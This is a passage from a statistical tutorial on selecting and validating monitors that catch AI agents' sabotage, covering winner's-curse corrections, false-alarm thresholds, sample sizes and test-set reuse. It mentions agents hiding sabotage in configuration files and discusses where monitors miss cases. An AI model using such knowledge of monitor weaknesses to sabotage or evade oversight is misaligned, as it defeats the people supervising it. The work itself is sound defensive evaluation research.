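where c is the median of the highest of m errors, measured in standard errors. For one finalist, c is zero and the score stays as it is. For four finalists with independent errors, each error must have a 0.5^(1/4), or 84%, chance of falling below c, so c is 1.00. If the errors have a correlation of 0.57, c falls to about 0.67.

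This correction is almost the same as subtracting the average optimism of m equally good detectors. It therefore assumes the worst case and subtracts the same amount whether the winner leads by one point or by ten. A clear winner's score has little optimism to remove, so the corrected estimate will usually be too low. The guarantee also limits only how often the estimate is too high, not by how much.

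### Inference conditional on having won

Andrews and colleagues use the size of the winner's lead. Their example is a randomized trial that assigns half its participants to a treatment, such as a job training program, and half to a control group. A policymaker will adopt whichever option has the better average outcome. We call the winner's result x₁ and the loser's x₂, and assume their errors are independent and normally distributed.

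If the loser's result is x₂, the winner's result must be above x₂, or it wouldn't have won. It therefore follows a bell curve with everything below x₂ cut off. If the winner's true value is μ and its standard error is σ, the probability of a result no higher than x₁ is

F(μ) = [Φ((x₁ − μ)/σ) − Φ((x₂ − μ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((x₂ − μ)/σ)]

The corrected estimate is the value of μ for which F(μ) is one half. It is equally likely to be too high or too low. The 95% interval runs from the μ for which F(μ) is 0.975 to the μ for which it is 0.025. Solving the equation for different leads gives:

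| Winner's lead, in standard errors | Reduction in its estimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 |

The correction vanishes for a clear winner, leaving the ordinary interval, but it gives absurd results for a near tie. With a standard error of 2 points, a measured catch rate of 80.2%, just ahead of a rival's 80.0%, would be corrected to about 66%. The estimate falls this far because a result just above the cutoff is typical of a bell curve centered far below it. Such a result gives little information about how far below, so the interval also becomes extremely long.

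*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows the same problem when testing whether the winner meets a fixed bar. The conditional test passes the winner only if its p-value is less than the permitted error rate times the runner-up's p-value. Two excellent detectors with p-values of 0.001 and 0.002 would both pass with Bonferroni's correction at 5%, but the better one would fail the conditional test because 0.001 is more than 5% of 0.002.

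The hybrid method limits the size of the correction and the length of the interval. It first computes a wide interval around the winner's score, using bounds that hold for all the candidates at once with a small error probability β. Berman and colleagues set β to 0.5% when the total permitted error is 5%. The method then repeats the conditional calculation, assuming also that the true value lies in the wide interval. This cuts off the bell curve on both sides, and a slightly stricter error level makes up for the chance that the assumption is wrong. The hybrid interval is never longer than the wide one. For a lead of 0.1 standard errors, the estimate falls by 2.9 standard errors instead of 6.8, which is still a large correction.

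In simulations by Andrews and colleagues with 50 options, the hybrid interval had a shorter median length than the ordinary simultaneous interval, no matter how far ahead the best option was. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes two weaknesses of the hybrid method. It relies on bell-shaped errors with a known or estimable covariance, and even for a clear winner its interval never quite matches the uncorrected one, because the method has already used part of its permitted error.

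The hybrid method also gives up the conditional method's guarantee that its intervals are right in 95% of the contests that A wins. Like simultaneous intervals, hybrid intervals are right in 95% of all contests, including those that another candidate wins. The difference matters most for a surprising winner. If A is much worse than B and wins only one contest in 1,000, its score in that contest must be very lucky. An interval could miss A's true rate every time A won and still be right in 95% of all contests.

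In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) say that the choice between a conditional and an average guarantee depends on the question. A claim made about a particular drug because it won needs the conditional guarantee, while a claim about the winner, whichever drug it is, may need only the average one. A company that tells an evaluator "we chose A, and it catches this much sabotage" is making the first kind of claim.

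One method avoids the long intervals of older conditional methods by making the choice slightly random. Each candidate's chance of selection rises steeply with its score, so a close runner-up sometimes wins and there is no sharp cutoff. The team sets in advance how much measured performance it is willing to give up on average. In one simulated example, the older intervals were about six times as long. The team has to randomize when it makes the choice, since it can't add this step afterward, and it may have to explain why it installed the monitor that scored second.

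These corrections can change the conclusion of a real study. Andrews and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment on charitable giving in which donors received different offers to match their gifts. The corrected estimates of the best-performing offer's effect were below the entire conventional confidence interval.

### Shrinkage toward the group mean

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy moves each candidate's score toward the prior mean by multiplying its distance from that mean by λ, the share of the scores' variance that reflects true quality. An empirical Bayes method estimates the prior from the scores, and Berman and colleagues' version uses the candidates' average score as the prior mean. If sampling error could explain all the variation in the scores, λ is zero and every candidate's adjusted score is that average. If the scores vary much more than sampling error could explain, λ is close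 to one and the scores hardly change.

The method needs only the scores and their standard errors, and its total error is often low because it adds little noise. Its guarantee holds only on average over many candidates, and only if their true scores follow the assumed bell curve. It will underestimate a detector whose true score is exceptionally high.

Andrews and colleagues tested shrinkage in simulations based on US data about children's economic prospects in different neighborhoods. The aim was to pick the most promising third of neighborhoods in each of 50 areas. Shrinkage reduced the winner's curse but didn't eliminate it. In the real data, the intervals from their own method were substantially wider than those from shrinkage.

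The estimate also depends on which detectors are in the group. If the company added ten obviously bad probes to its comparison, the scores would vary more and λ would rise, so the estimate for the winner would fall less. But the winner's top rivals would be as close as before, and luck would have raised its score by just as much. The company should therefore shrink the winner's score toward the average of the detectors that had a real chance of winning.

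### Rerunning the contest on fewer cases

The last remedy uses the data to imitate the selection itself. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, developed it for public leaderboards of language models. They call the full method RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report), and it also estimates how uncertain each model's rank is. Its input is a table with a row for each task and a column for each model. To correct the top score:

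1. Draw m of the N tasks at random, with replacement. By default, m is N^0.9, rounded down.
2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks and find the new winner.
3. Subtract that model's score on all N tasks from its score on the drawn tasks. The difference is the excess that it gained by winning this draw.
4. Repeat 5,000 times and average the excess.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores on fewer tasks are noisier than scores on the full set.
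6. Subtract the result from the top score on the leaderboard.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw N tasks each time. The measured gaps between models are partly luck, but this method treats them as real, so the original leader wins too many of the draws and the correction is too small. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, so nearly tied models swap ranks more often. Xu and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the correction removes the main part of the bias if models are either exactly tied or separated by a fixed gap.

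They applied RULER to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, with 173 models. Each draw had 268 tasks. The two models tied for first place solved 79.2% of the tasks, and RULER reduced this to 78.3%. This 0.9-point correction is an average over the two tied positions. For first position alone, the correction is 1.12 points. During 2025, the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

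A test of the method split each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, picked the winner on one half, corrected its score, and compared that with the same model's score on the other half. The correction reduced the average absolute error for the top model from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points, but results varied between benchmarks. On one with 50 tasks, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high before the correction and 3.2 points too high after it. On another with 50 tasks, the corrected score was 1.6 points too low.

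RULER can also correct a score that needs almost no correction. In a simulation of two models 10 points apart, the winner's true bias was about 0.01 points, but RULER subtracted 0.18. Another weakness is that no rule gives the best value of m, the number of tasks to draw. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, drawing N^0.4 tasks instead of N^0.9 would raise the correction from 1.12 to 1.91 points.

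These scores all come from language models solving tasks, not monitors detecting harm. Much of the method also applies to a monitor's catch rate at a fixed threshold, because that too is an average of yes-or-no results. Each harmful transcript takes the place of a task, and the monitors' errors can be correlated in any way. The transcripts have to be independent draws, or the engineers again have to resample whole scenarios. The list of monitors also has to be fixed, because tuning them on the same cases adds a bias that RULER doesn't measure. The proof doesn't apply to AUROC, which compares pairs of cases. The results on 50-task benchmarks give a team with only 50 harmful transcripts reason to be cautious.

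### Lowest bias, lowest error and correct coverage

A correction can have almost no bias and still give poor estimates, for example if they are 5 points too high half the time and 5 points too low the other half. Xu and colleagues simulated 100 leaderboards modeled on SWE-bench Verified, so that they knew each model's true score, and compared four corrections on them. The typical error in the table is the root mean squared error, which counts both bias and random variation.

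| Correction to the winner's score | Average bias left | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |
| RULER | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |

Repeated half-splits had the least bias, but RULER had the smallest typical error because its corrections varied less. Shrinkage removed only about a fifth of the bias, probably because the 173 models varied so widely in strength that the method lowered the top scores only slightly.

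Berman and colleagues made a broader comparison, which included confidence intervals. One set of simulations imitated experiments on a commercial platform for testing versions of websites. Each had two to ten versions and 5,700 visitors, and most versions had no effect. The recommended methods were:

| Goal | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Least bias in the winner's estimate | Cross-fitting |
| Smallest squared error | Shrinkage |
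| Intervals that cover the true value 95% of the time | Empirical likelihood |
| Smallest selection loss | Pick the top raw score |

Empirical likelihood builds an interval by reweighting the observed data to fit each possible true value and keeping the values that don't require too much reweighting. It uses a different cutoff when the top options are nearly tied.

The best method also changed with the size of the true differences. In simulations with two options and 20 to 100 people, the uncorrected score did best on every goal when one option was far ahead. When the options were equal, cross-fitting had the least bias, but sample splitting gave more reliable intervals. With yes-or-no outcomes and small samples, both sample splitting and the hybrid method produced intervals that were too short, while empirical likelihood intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. This last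 result is the most relevant for small tests of monitors, because a detector either catches a case or misses it.

A team should therefore decide how it will use the estimate. A small typical error matters most if the team is forecasting how much sabotage will get through, while the interval's coverage matters most if it is making a promise to a regulator.

### Three estimates for monitor A

The company has no fresh transcripts, so it has to work with the test results. A, B, C and D caught 81.5%, 80%, 78% and 76.25% of the 400 harmful transcripts. Suppose A caught 30 that B missed and B caught 24 that A missed. Together with the earlier counts for C and D, this implies a correlation of about 0.57 between A's errors and those of each other survivor. Assuming the same correlation for the other pairs, three of the remedies give:

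| Remedy | Estimate of A's catch rate | 95% bound or interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 77.7% to 85.3% |
| Simultaneous bounds | 80.2% | At least 77.0% |
| Conditional on winning | 81.4% | 76.7% to 85.3% |
| Shrinkage | 80.6% | None guaranteed |

The estimate from simultaneous bounds is the median-conservative one, which subtracts 0.67 times A's standard error of 1.9 points. The lower bound uses an error level of 1.6% instead of 5%. Without correction for choosing among four monitors, a one-sided bound would be 78.1%.

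The conditional estimate hardly changes, even though A leads B by only 1.5 points. Their errors are correlated, so a sample that lowered A's score would usually have lowered B's too, and A's score could have fallen 3.6 points, to 77.9%, before B overtook it. That is nearly two standard errors, so A's win is only weak evidence that it was lucky. The company also would not have reported A's rate if A had failed its test against the incumbent. Andrews and colleagues' method can account for that condition too, which lowers the bottom of the interval to about 76% but barely changes the estimate.

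The shrinkage calculation starts with the average of the four scores, 78.9%, and their variance, 5.3. Sampling error that the monitors don't share accounts for about 1.8 of that variance, which leaves 3.5 for true differences. λ is then 3.5/5.3, or 0.66, so the estimate keeps about two-thirds of A's 2.6-point lead over the average and comes to about 80.6%. If the company had wrongly treated the errors as independent, λ would have been about 0.2 and the estimate 79.5%. Even the 80.6% figure is rough, because it is based on only four monitors.

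The three estimates are within 1.2 points of each other, but A's true rate could easily be 3 or 4 points away from any of them because of sampling error alone. Screening on separate data has already prevented most of the optimism. If the company had stopped after screening, it might have quoted 88%. It could now plan for a catch rate of 80% or 81% and promise at least 77%.

A flagged 42 of the 4,000 harmless transcripts in the test set, a false positive rate of 1.05%. This estimate needs almost no correction because the company ranked the monitors on harmful transcripts, and luck on those doesn't affect how many harmless ones A flagged. A also had to pass the false alarm requirement, but allowing for that raises the estimate by only about 0.02 percentage points.

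## Thresholds, low false-alarm rates and the number of cases needed

At 10 million transcripts a month, A's false positive rate of 1.05% means about 105,000 false alarms. The 95% upper bound on that rate is 1.36%, which would mean 136,000. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a phishing filter with a 1% false positive rate sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day, or 750 if the true rate is 1.5%.

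### Why a few cases decide the result

Many classifiers have plenty of positive and negative cases, and their users can accept a false positive rate of 5% or 10%. A monitor has few harmful cases and is usable only at much lower false positive rates, at the far left of its ROC curve. A threshold that flags 1% of 4,000 harmless transcripts depends on where the 40 highest-scoring ones happen to fall, and a threshold that flags 0.1% depends on only four.

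Suppose a team sets the threshold on the test data so that the monitor flags exactly a share f of the harmless transcripts. The standard error of its catch rate t is then roughly

√( t(1 − t)/n₁ + s² × f(1 − f)/n₀ )

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless transcripts, and s is the slope of the ROC curve at f. The slope is the number of points of catch rate that one more point of false positive rate buys. If harmful and harmless scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, a monitor that catches 80% at a false positive rate of 1% has these errors with 400 harmful and 4,000 harmless transcripts:

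| False positive rate | Catch rate | Error from the harmful cases | Error from placing the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 0.8 points | 0.2 points | 0.9 points |
| 1% | 80% | 2.0 points | 1.7 points | 2.6 points |
| 0.1% | 53% | 2.5 points | 5.9 points | 6.4 points |

At 0.1%, most of the error comes from the harmless transcripts, because the curve is steep there. Harmless transcripts are easy to get, so the company should collect far more of them than it needs at 1%. With 40,000 harmless transcripts, the threshold error at 0.1% would fall from 5.9 points to 1.9.

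### A threshold is a selected candidate

A common way to set a threshold is to choose the loosest one whose measured false-alarm rate is within the limit. This favors thresholds whose measured rate is low by luck.

With 1,000 harmless transcripts and a 1% limit on false positives, the chosen threshold flags ten transcripts. The ideal threshold would flag exactly 1% of all harmless work. The chosen threshold is looser than the ideal one whenever ten or fewer of the 1,000 transcripts score above the ideal one, which has a 58% chance of happening. On average, the chosen threshold's true false positive rate is 1.1%.

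In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets with a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate. Only about half of the thresholds set to meet this limit had a true false-alarm rate below it, and cross-validation did no better.

Their remedy is to choose a stricter threshold, using the same binomial calculation. If a threshold flags x of n harmless cases that the team didn't use to train the detector, the probability that its true rate exceeds the limit α is at most

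P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ x)

The team takes the largest x for which this is 5% or less. A milder alternative keeps the true rate within the limit on average over repeated samples, but not in nearly every sample. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes both kinds of guarantee and notes that the stronger one typically needs more data. For a limit of 1%, the number of harmless cases that a threshold may flag is:

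| Harmless cases | Measured rate within 1% | True rate within 1% on average | 95% sure that the true rate is within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 39 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 83 |

With fewer than 299 harmless cases, no threshold can give the guarantee in the last column, even if it flags none of them. The minimum number of cases is log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the limit on the false-alarm rate and δ is the permitted chance of being wrong. This is 59 cases for a limit of 5% and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%.

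The first row is an example of the rule of three. If an event never occurs in n independent cases, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact form, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A monitor that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless transcripts could still have a false positive rate of 1%, which for this company would be 100,000 false alarms a month. Likewise, a monitor that catches 20 out of 20 harmful cases could still miss 14% of sabotage.

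### Testing a fixed list of thresholds

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a multiple testing problem. The team writes down a list of thresholds and tests, for each one, the null hypothesis that its error rate is above the limit. It then applies a correction that controls the familywise error rate. As with the survivors, it may install any threshold that passes, and it may even use the same data to pick the one that does best on some other measure. (The winner's score on that other measure will tend to be too high.)

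Suppose the company wants to promise that A flags at most 1% of harmless work. It lists five thresholds and runs A on 4,000 fresh harmless transcripts. From strictest to loosest, the thresholds flag 8, 17, 27, 35 and 44 transcripts. The exact binomial p-values are below 0.001 for the first two and 0.019, 0.24 and 0.77 for the other three. Bonferroni's correction sets the limit at 0.01, so only the first two pass.

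Fixed-sequence testing, which means testing in a set order and stopping at the first failure, lets the company use the full 5% for each test. It suits thresholds well because they have an obvious order, from strictest to loosest. A looser threshold flags everything that a stricter one flags, so the false positive rate cannot fall along the list. The third threshold now passes and the fourth fails, so the company can install the third, which flagged 27.

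In the bell-curve model above, keeping the promise by lowering A's false positive rate to 27 in 4,000 would also lower its catch rate by about 5 points, nearly all of its lead over the incumbent. The company would have to hold the incumbent to the same promise before comparing the two again.

The method extends to several detectors. If the company ran a separate sequence for each of its four survivors at a significance level of 1.25%, the loosest passing threshold could flag at most 26 of the 4,000 transcripts, compared with 29 for a single detector. For all 20 candidates, the limit would be 23. When a system has two thresholds, such as a probe that passes suspicious transcripts to an LLM monitor, there is no single natural order for testing the pairs of thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest learning an order from a separate part of the data.

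The choice of p-value matters a great deal at low false-alarm rates. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes the procedure for several thresholds using a p-value from Hoeffding's inequality, e^(−2m(α − r)²), where m is the number of cases, α is the limit and r is the measured rate. With 4,000 transcripts and a limit of 1%, this p-value is 0.45 even if the monitor flags nothing, so no threshold could pass. The paper also allows a tighter version, but the exact binomial test is the natural choice for a simple count of false alarms. A general bound in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) is also loose at low rates. For a threshold set to a 1% false-alarm rate on 4,000 cases, it would guarantee only that the true rate is below about 3.1%, whereas the exact binomial bound is 1.3%.

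### Chance or a change in the traffic

These guarantees assume that future harmless cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When they do, calibration can work well. In *Steer-to-Detect* (2026), which detects text written by language models, thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate produced rates of 0.80% to 1.30% on the test sets. In *ConformalGuard*, ordinary threshold tuning missed a 1% target by about 1.2 percentage points on average and 3.0 in the worst case, even on test data from the same source, while a method with a guarantee stayed within the target.

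Changes in the traffic can cause far larger errors in the expected false-alarm rate than sampling does. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a threshold for a text-similarity guardrail on AI agents so that it raised no alerts in 192 harmless cases for either of two models. On new request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. The exact 95% upper bound for 0 out of 192 is 1.5%, so chance can't plausibly explain rates of 8% and 36%.

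*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from one public collection of chats. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from another collection. With 10,000 prompts, sampling error in the false-alarm rate is about 0.1 percentage points, so a larger sample from the first collection would hardly have reduced this gap. To stay at 1% on the second collection, the monitors needed thresholds that flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of prompts from the first.

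The company should therefore recheck its threshold on recent harmless work after any large change in what its agents do.

### Seven rules and a 2.5% limit

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the correction can matter when a team selects under a risk limit. The experiment studied rules that predict which of two AI responses a person prefers overall from that person's ratings on four criteria. These rules pose the same problem as monitors, because a looser rule decides more cases but makes more mistakes. The aim is to decide as many cases as possible with at most 2.5% of decisions contradicting the person's stated preference.

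Seven candidate rules were tested on 21,044 comparisons, and six passed easily. The seventh, which was the loosest, made 404 errors in 17,621 decisions, or 2.3%. It failed under Bonferroni's correction for seven rules, which put the upper bound on its error rate at 2.584%. It passed under Holm's correction, which tests the largest p-value last and against the full 5%, because its p-value was 0.0397.

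That one verdict changed the outcome. Pan and colleagues chose from four sets of candidates, each with three threshold rules and one alternative. Under Bonferroni, the chosen rules decided between 65% and 80% of later comparisons, depending on the set. Under Holm, they chose the loosest rule from all four sets, and it decided 88%. Its error rate on the later data was 1.9%, so in this case the stricter Bonferroni correction had excluded a rule that met the limit.

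The result under Holm was fragile, however. Some people may have contributed several comparisons, and the data don't identify them, so there may be fewer independent cases than comparisons. Pan and colleagues therefore repeated the selection for a range of hypothetical effective sample sizes. At 75% of the full size, the loosest rule failed under Holm, and the choices reverted to those made under Bonferroni. The Bonferroni choices didn't change until the effective size fell to about 6% of the full size. A team that can't rule out some clustering in its cases should be wary of a candidate that only just passes.

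A rule can also meet an overall limit and still have a high error rate in a subgroup. One of the passing rules made 756 more decisions on the later data than a stricter rule did, and 3.9% of those extra decisions were wrong, although the rule's overall error rate was still below 1%. Similarly, a monitor that flags 1% of all harmless work could flag 10% of one team's. When Pan and colleagues required each of six demographic groups to meet the limit, the chosen rule decided only 65% of cases.

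### Three ways to compare detectors

The company compared its monitors at thresholds that it had fixed beforehand. It could instead have reset each threshold on the test data to flag exactly 1% of harmless transcripts, or compared partial AUROCs. In the bell-curve model, with 400 harmful and 4,000 harmless transcripts, a monitor that catches 80% at a false positive rate of 1% and a rival that catches 85% would compare as follows:

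| Measure | Monitor's true score | Standard error | Rival's lead | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate at a threshold fixed beforehand | 80% | 2.0 points | 5.0 points | 2.5 |
| Catch rate at a measured false positive rate of 1% | 80% | 2.6 points | 5.0 points | 1.9 |
| Partial AUROC, false positive rates of 0 to 1% | 0.69 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 1.9 |
| Partial AUROC, false positive rates of 0 to 20% | 0.94 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 2.0 |

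(The standard errors are for one monitor. Running both on the same transcripts makes all four comparisons more precise.)

A fixed threshold gives the least noisy comparison and describes the detector that the company would install, but it makes a detector with a slightly looser threshold look better than it is. Near a false positive rate of 1%, the catch rate rises about 10 times as fast as the false positive rate, so A's extra 0.05 points of false alarms may account for half a point of its 5.5-point lead. The half-point margin that the company allowed in its false-alarm test looks generous, because loosening a threshold from 1% to 1.5% would raise the catch rate from 80% to about 84% without any improvement in the detector.

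Resetting the thresholds removes that advantage but adds noise from estimating where to set them. It is also awkward for a prompted monitor that scores from 1 to 10, because moving the threshold by one point might raise the share of harmless transcripts it flags from 0.4% to 3%.

Partial AUROC averages over many thresholds, but this doesn't necessarily make it more precise. Over the narrow window, it includes the steepest part of the curve, where the noise is greatest. Over the wide window, the noise is much smaller, but so is the difference between the two monitors. The wide window does slightly better here only because the better monitor is ahead at every false positive rate. If two curves cross at a false positive rate of 5%, the wide window could favor the wrong monitor. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial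 areas can lack power and depend strongly on the chosen range. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes a comparison of CT readings in which two curves differed significantly at a false positive rate of 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

Partial AUROC is a reasonable score for screening, when the team hasn't yet chosen thresholds. The final test should use the thresholds the company plans to use in deployment.

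### How many harmful cases a comparison needs

For a one-sided comparison of two detectors on the same cases, Zarathu, a website with statistical code, gives a formula from Connor (1987):

n = [ (z₁ √ψ + z₂ √(ψ − d²)) / d ]²

Here d is the true difference in catch rates and ψ is the share of discordant cases. z₁ comes from the permitted false positive rate of the test (1.645 for 5%) and z₂ from the desired power (0.842 for 80%). A and the incumbent disagreed on 58 of 400 harmful transcripts, so 15% is a realistic value for ψ. To detect a gain of 5 points,

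n = [ (1.645 × 0.387 + 0.842 × 0.384) / 0.05 ]² ≈ 369

If the company tests several detectors with Bonferroni's correction, z₁ rises to 2.241 for four and 2.807 for 20. The number of harmful cases needed becomes:

| True gain in catch rate | One comparison | Four survivors | All 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 91 | 140 | 197 |
| 5 points | 369 | 568 | 796 |
| 3 points | 1,029 | 1,582 | 2,216 |

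The number of cases needed depends much more on the size of the gain than on the number of detectors. It roughly doubles when the number of comparisons rises from one to 20, but grows 11-fold when the gain to be detected falls from 10 points to 3. With 400 harmful transcripts and four remaining detectors, the company's test was too small to detect a 5-point gain reliably.

The formula is an approximation. The statistical software company SAS notes that another formula is slightly more accurate but can underestimate the number of cases needed. In simulations by Fagerland and colleagues, the mid-p test needed at most three more pairs than the approximate test, and the exact test needed noticeably more.

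The discordant share is the hardest input to guess. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a range for it, from the difference between the two catch rates up to the share expected if the two detectors' results are independent. For catch rates of 76% and 81%, the range is 5% to 34%, so a single comparison could need from 122 to 836 harmful cases. The share can be even higher if each detector tends to catch what the other misses. In the unlikely case that the detectors never both missed the same transcript, they would disagree on 43% of cases, and the comparison would need about 1,060. The share would be near the low end for two probes on neighboring layers, and higher for a probe and a prompted monitor.

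McCray, Titman and colleagues (2017), in *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies*, had the same difficulty with a trial of an extra scan for pancreatic cancer. They wanted to detect a rise in the true positive rate from 81% to 90%, which would take between 186 and 598 participants, depending on how far the two procedures overlapped. They recalculated the number after 187 people had taken part. Putting the observed overlap straight into the formula gave 242, but they warn against this because slightly different results would have given a sample size of −22. Their own method weighs all the overlaps possible given the assumed rates, and in simulations it kept the rate of false claims stable.

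The company can get a first estimate from its screening set. It can also update that estimate partway through the test if someone reports only how many cases are discordant, without revealing which detector got them right.

About half of the people in that trial were expected to have cancer. If sabotage appears in only 10 of every 100,000 transcripts, collecting 369 real cases would require correctly labeling about 3.7 million transcripts. Reviewing only flagged transcripts would require less labeling, but it would mostly find sabotage that the current monitor already catches. This is why teams stage harmful cases and have small test sets.

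Comparing areas under ROC curves needs a different sample-size calculation. The tutorial *Ready to ROC* recommends simulating the study many times and counting how often it detects the difference. For partial areas, 1,000 simulations can take one to two hours.

### When the cases cannot be had

Suppose a team has 50 harmful cases, and two monitors disagree on 15% of them. A single comparison then has 80% power only if one monitor's detection rate is at least about 13 percentage points higher than the other's. If the team corrects for comparing 20 candidates, no possible gain gives it 80% power, because the difference in detection rates can't exceed the share of cases on which the monitors disagree.

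The first step is to test fewer candidates. The team can drop some for reasons that require no labeled cases, such as price or speed, or because they nearly duplicate others. It can also choose one favorite in advance and test only that one.

If a new detector is much cheaper, the company only needs it to be not much worse, which may be easier to show than that it is better. The company can test whether the new detector is worse by less than a margin set beforehand, as it did for false alarms. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Suppose again that A is an expensive prompted monitor and B a cheap probe. B is 1.5 points behind A, with a standard error of 1.8. For a margin of 5 points, the p-value is 0.028, so the company can conclude that B is less than 5 points worse. For a margin of 3 points, the p-value is 0.21, so the company can't conclude that B is less than 3 points worse.

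Such tests don't always need fewer cases. If two detectors are equally good and disagree on 15% of cases, the simplest formula gives about 371 harmful cases to show that one is less than 5 percentage points worse, and over 2,300 for a 2-point margin. A more cautious formula in *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a dental trial protocol, gives 493 for the 5-point margin. The margin should reflect how many more cases the company is willing to miss. At 1,000 cases of sabotage a month, 5 points is 50 more missed cases. If the company replaced its monitor three times, each time with one up to 5 points worse, it could lose up to 15 points without failing a test. To avoid this, it should compare every new monitor with the same reference.

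Often there won't be enough data to answer either question. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision software, allows a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. The inconclusive verdict is useful for monitors, because a test on 50 harmful cases could easily miss a 10-point difference.

When the data can't separate several detectors, the team still has to install one. It can reasonably choose the cheapest, the fastest, or the one whose alarms reviewers find easiest to check, and it should report that it chose on those grounds.

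## Reused test sets and unreported candidates

The corrections so far assume that the company fixed its list of candidates before it saw any test results. Suppose its engineers read the 74 harmful transcripts that A missed. Many of them involve sabotage hidden in configuration files, so the engineers add an instruction about such files to A's prompt. The new monitor, E, catches 340 of the same 400 transcripts, or 85%. Some of the improvement is probably real, because other agents will hide sabotage in configuration files too. The rest comes from details of these 400 transcripts that won't recur, and the company can't use these transcripts to measure how large each part is.

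Counting E as a fifth candidate doesn't solve the problem, because Bonferroni's correction works for a list of candidates chosen without using the test transcripts. With a different 400 transcripts, A would have missed different cases and the engineers would have written a different prompt for E. The correction would have to cover every monitor they might have written.

### How fast the bias can grow

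The same thing can happen when engineers see only scores. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), if a team fixes k models in advance and tests them on n cases, the measured scores are all within about √(log k / n) of the true ones. If the team can use earlier scores to design later models, the error can be as large as about √(k / n).

A simple strategy comes close to this worst case. Suppose a test set has 200 harmful and 200 harmless transcripts. A developer could submit k detectors that classify each transcript by tossing a coin, and note each one's accuracy. The developer could then reverse the answers of those that scored below 50% and build a final detector that takes a majority vote of all k. Each detector in the vote is right slightly more than half the time on these 400 transcripts, and the vote adds up those small advantages.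 On new transcripts, the final detector would still be right only 50% of the time.

| Coin-tossing detectors, k | Average top score among them | Average score of the final vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| 100 | 56.3% | 65.5% |
| 400 | 57.4% | 78.8% |

Mania and colleagues explain the growth by counting the models a team could have ended up with. A score on 400 transcripts can take 401 values. If the team designs its fifth candidate after seeing four scores, there are 401⁴, or about 26 billion, possible sets of scores, and each could have led to a different candidate. In general, with n transcripts, there are up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible candidates in round k. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to k, so the formula for a fixed list gives an error of about √(k / n), apart from a factor that depends on log n.

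The engineers could limit the count by learning only whether each candidate passed some bar. Four results could then lead to at most 16 different fifth candidates, few enough to make Bonferroni's correction practical again.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015) used this idea in *The Ladder*, an algorithm for running a public leaderboard. Adapted to catch rates, it works as follows:

1. Choose a step size, such as 3 points.
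2. When a team submits a candidate, compute its catch rate on the hidden test set.
3. If that rate is more than 3 points above the score on the board, put the new score on the board, rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. (The first candidate always goes on the board.)
4. Otherwise, show the old score again and reveal nothing else.

The board would show A's 81.5% as 81%. A new monitor that caught 83% wouldn't change the board, and the engineers wouldn't learn whether it had scored 83% or 60%. One that caught 84.5% would raise the board to 84%. The coin-tossing strategy would fail because the board would change for only a few of the 100 detectors, so the attacker couldn't tell which of the others had scored above 50%.

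With steps of 3 points, the score on the board can rise at most about 33 times, however many candidates a team submits. Blum and Hardt proved that this score stays close to the true score of the best candidate so far. For k candidates and n test cases, the error is at most of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3), so the number of candidates affects the bound only through its logarithm. With 20 candidates and 400 cases, this expression is already 28 points before any constants, so the company can't rely on the guarantee. It can still use the rule to limit how much its engineers learn from the test set. Another version of the algorithm avoids the need to choose a step size by using the standard error of the difference between the new candidate and the previous best.

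### The reusable holdout

The Ladder reports only the best score so far. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that gives an answer about every candidate. The team has one set of cases that it can study freely and a hidden set that only the algorithm can read. For the company, these could be the screening set and the test set.

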